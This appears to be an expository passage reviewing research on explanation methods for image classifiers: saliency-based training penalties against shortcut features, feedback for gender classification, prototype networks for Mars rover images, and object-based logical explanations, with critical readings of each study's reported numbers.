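If penalties worked by correcting a network's map, the networks with the best maps should also do best on new images. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having networks tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In the training images, a small box sat in one bottom corner for one class and in the opposite bottom corner for the other. The test images had the corners swapped. An ordinary network learned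 the position of the box and got the test images completely wrong.

Penalising gradients outside the crosses moved the maps off the box and prevented this failure, but training was unstable and the networks never reached the best possible score. A simpler method, scrambling all the pixels outside the crosses during training, hid the box from the network. That network did well on the test images even though its maps still marked the box. On scans from public medical collections, training with experts' outlines improved accuracy when the test scans differed from the training scans. However, Viviano and colleagues found no strong link between how far a network's maps moved towards the outlines and how much its accuracy improved.

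#### Three kinds of shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) made a more systematic comparison. They placed small pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They compared four ways of using the garment's outline in training. Two act on the explanation, by penalising importance outside the garment or by aligning the map with that outline. The other two change the training images. One adds images of the garment alone, and the other trains the network to give uncertain predictions when the garment is missing.

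The methods that acted on the map raised the share of importance inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It also made the network better at classifying the garment by itself and worse at guessing the label from the shortcut by itself. It helped most with the corner square and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the label. It helped less with the colour cast, because a cut-out garment still has the cast on it.

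Even these gains are probably overestimates. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the images with random shortcuts, then reported that same accuracy. Someone whose data all contain the shortcut can't choose the strength that way.

A map can improve more than the network it explains. When the corner square was at its strongest, combining all four methods raised accuracy, made the network rely more on the garment, and moved the maps towards it. Yet the maps did worse on a removal test. Dembinsky and colleagues attribute this to the network still responding somewhat to the square, while its maps had moved almost entirely to the garment. The original maps, which marked the square, were less plausible but more faithful.

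#### Classifying people as men or women

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty, counterexamples and a combination of the two on photographs that each show one person. They used existing outlines of the people in place of user feedback. The table shows the original network and four of the 22 corrected versions. Overlap measures how well the heat map matches the person's outline, from 0 to 1. The last column shows how the errors divide between photographs of men and of women.

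| Training | Overlap | Accuracy | Errors, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.316 | 74.58% | 46.2% / 53.8% |
| Counterexamples, best accuracy | 0.343 | 75.42% | 47.2% / 52.8% |
| Counterexamples, best overlap | 0.502 | 66.10% | 48.0% / 52.0% |
| Counterexamples, most even errors | 0.229 | 71.19% | 51.3% / 48.7% |
| Penalty, best accuracy | 0.356 | 72.35% | 47.0% / 53.0% |

Satriani and colleagues conclude that such feedback can guide a network towards relevant features and reduce bias, usually with a small loss of accuracy. In the individual results, however, the version with the best overlap lost more than eight points of accuracy, and the one with the most even errors had the worst overlap. The largest gain in accuracy, 0.84 points, is about two photographs in a test set of 257. The outlines also include clothes, so a network that judged people by their clothes would still produce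 a map inside the outlines.

### A classifier for photographs from Mars

Bhavan Vasu, who worked on Kitware's search system, later helped build explanations into a classifier itself. In *Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), Vasu, Lu and colleagues set out to help people search NASA's archive of planetary images. An existing classifier labelled photographs from the Curiosity rover with classes such as "wheel", "sun" and "night sky". The team chose not to add heat maps to it, partly because they considered Grad-CAM unreliable on repetitive patterns such as rocks.

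Their replacement uses ProtoPNet, a design from 2019. The network learns ten prototypes per class, each of which corresponds to a patch of a training image. For a new photograph, it measures how strongly the best-matching region resembles each prototype, $m_j$, and computes the class score as a weighted sum:

$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, m_j$$

The user sees the matching region, the training patch it resembles and the weight. A heat map shows where the match is, and the training patch indicates what the network matched. In one error, the network labelled a photograph of the sun "night sky", and the three strongest matches were patches of empty sky. The weights can be negative, so the display can also include evidence against a class, which Grad-CAM discards.

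This reduced accuracy somewhat. The archive displays only labels with a confidence of at least 90%, so the table also shows how many of those labels were correct and how many images fell below the threshold.

| | Test accuracy | Accuracy of confident labels | Images below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, ordinary | 81.3% | 85.6% | 12.0% |
| VGG19, prototypes | 75.1% | 82.5% | 19.8% |
| ResNet18, ordinary | 79.5% | 86.3% | 15.5% |
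| ResNet18, prototypes | 74.8% | 83.0% | 24.5% |

Vasu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as about 2.5 percentage points, but this refers to confident labels, for which the table implies slightly more than 3 points. On all test images, the loss was 6.2 points for VGG19 and 4.7 for ResNet18. Adding a training term that makes the prototypes of a class more varied raised test accuracy by about two points, but the losses above don't include this gain. Adjusting the confidence scores of the VGG19 version raised its accuracy to 79.6%, and 94.9% of its confident labels were then right, but more than half of the images fell below the confidence threshold.

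The planned feedback would work more slowly than Kitware's search loop. Archive users would report wrong labels or misleading evidence. The team would collect the reports in a database, look for common causes, correct labels or add training images, and retrain the classifier. A report would therefore not change the results of the search in progress. The team also planned a user study to find out how many prototypes to show and how much feedback people would be willing to give.

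All of this was still a plan in 2024. The paper says both that the new classifier will replace the old one and that it will be evaluated for deployment. It reports no launch or user feedback, so it doesn't show whether the system went into service.

### Explanations that name objects

*Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, January 2026) explains classifications in words instead of coloured regions. Its method looks for small sets of objects that keep a class score high, much as Shitole and colleagues did with patches. It needs an outline and a name for every object in the photograph. It blurs everything, reveals objects one at a time, and keeps the most promising combinations. A set is sufficient if it gives the class at least 95% of its original score and no smaller part of the set does.

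Suppose a photograph of a bedroom contains a bed, a wall and a lamp, and its "bedroom" score is 10, so that a set needs 9.5:

| Visible | Score | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 9.7 | Yes |
| Wall | 6.0 | No |
| Lamp | 3.0 | No |
| Wall and lamp | 9.6 | Yes |

The explanation is "bed, or wall and lamp". It leaves out "bed and wall" because the bed alone is enough. The test uses only the score for "bedroom", so passing it doesn't guarantee that "bedroom" ranks first. With only the wall and the lamp visible, "living room" might score higher.

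Names make it possible to combine the explanations of many photographs, which is hard with heat maps because the bed is in a different place each time. A second program picks the sets of names that explain the most photographs of a class. For one classifier's bedrooms, the top sets were "bed" (26% of the photographs) and "wall and bed" (25%). Rarer sets included "wall and sofa" (5%) and "wall" alone (4%). A developer might well want to look at the photographs in which a wall was enough. For the two classes shown in detail, about 20 sets explained roughly 85% of new photographs.

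The method can also produce a single list of rules for all classes, such as "a scene with a window, a table and a chair is a dining room". On scenes from the ADE20K collection, these rules gave the same answer as the classifier for 73.5% of new photographs with VGG-19 and 75.7% with a vision transformer. With parts of objects from another collection, agreement was only 50% to 53%. Vasu and colleagues divide 75.7% by the transformer's accuracy of about 90% and conclude that the rules explain about 85% of its behaviour. This division is unnecessary if the 75.7% already measures agreement with the classifier, as they define it.

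A removal test also indicates what the rules miss. After the program blurred every object named in an explanation, the class kept an average of 11% of its score with VGG-19 on the ADE20K scenes but 31% with the transformer, which was evidently also using something other than those objects.

Like a heat map, the explanation leaves the classifier unchanged, and Vasu and colleagues didn't test whether people understand it better. It can also include only what someone has outlined. If a watermark on the wall has no outline of its own, the explanation will attribute its effect to "wall". A heat map with a fine enough grid might have marked the corner containing the watermark.
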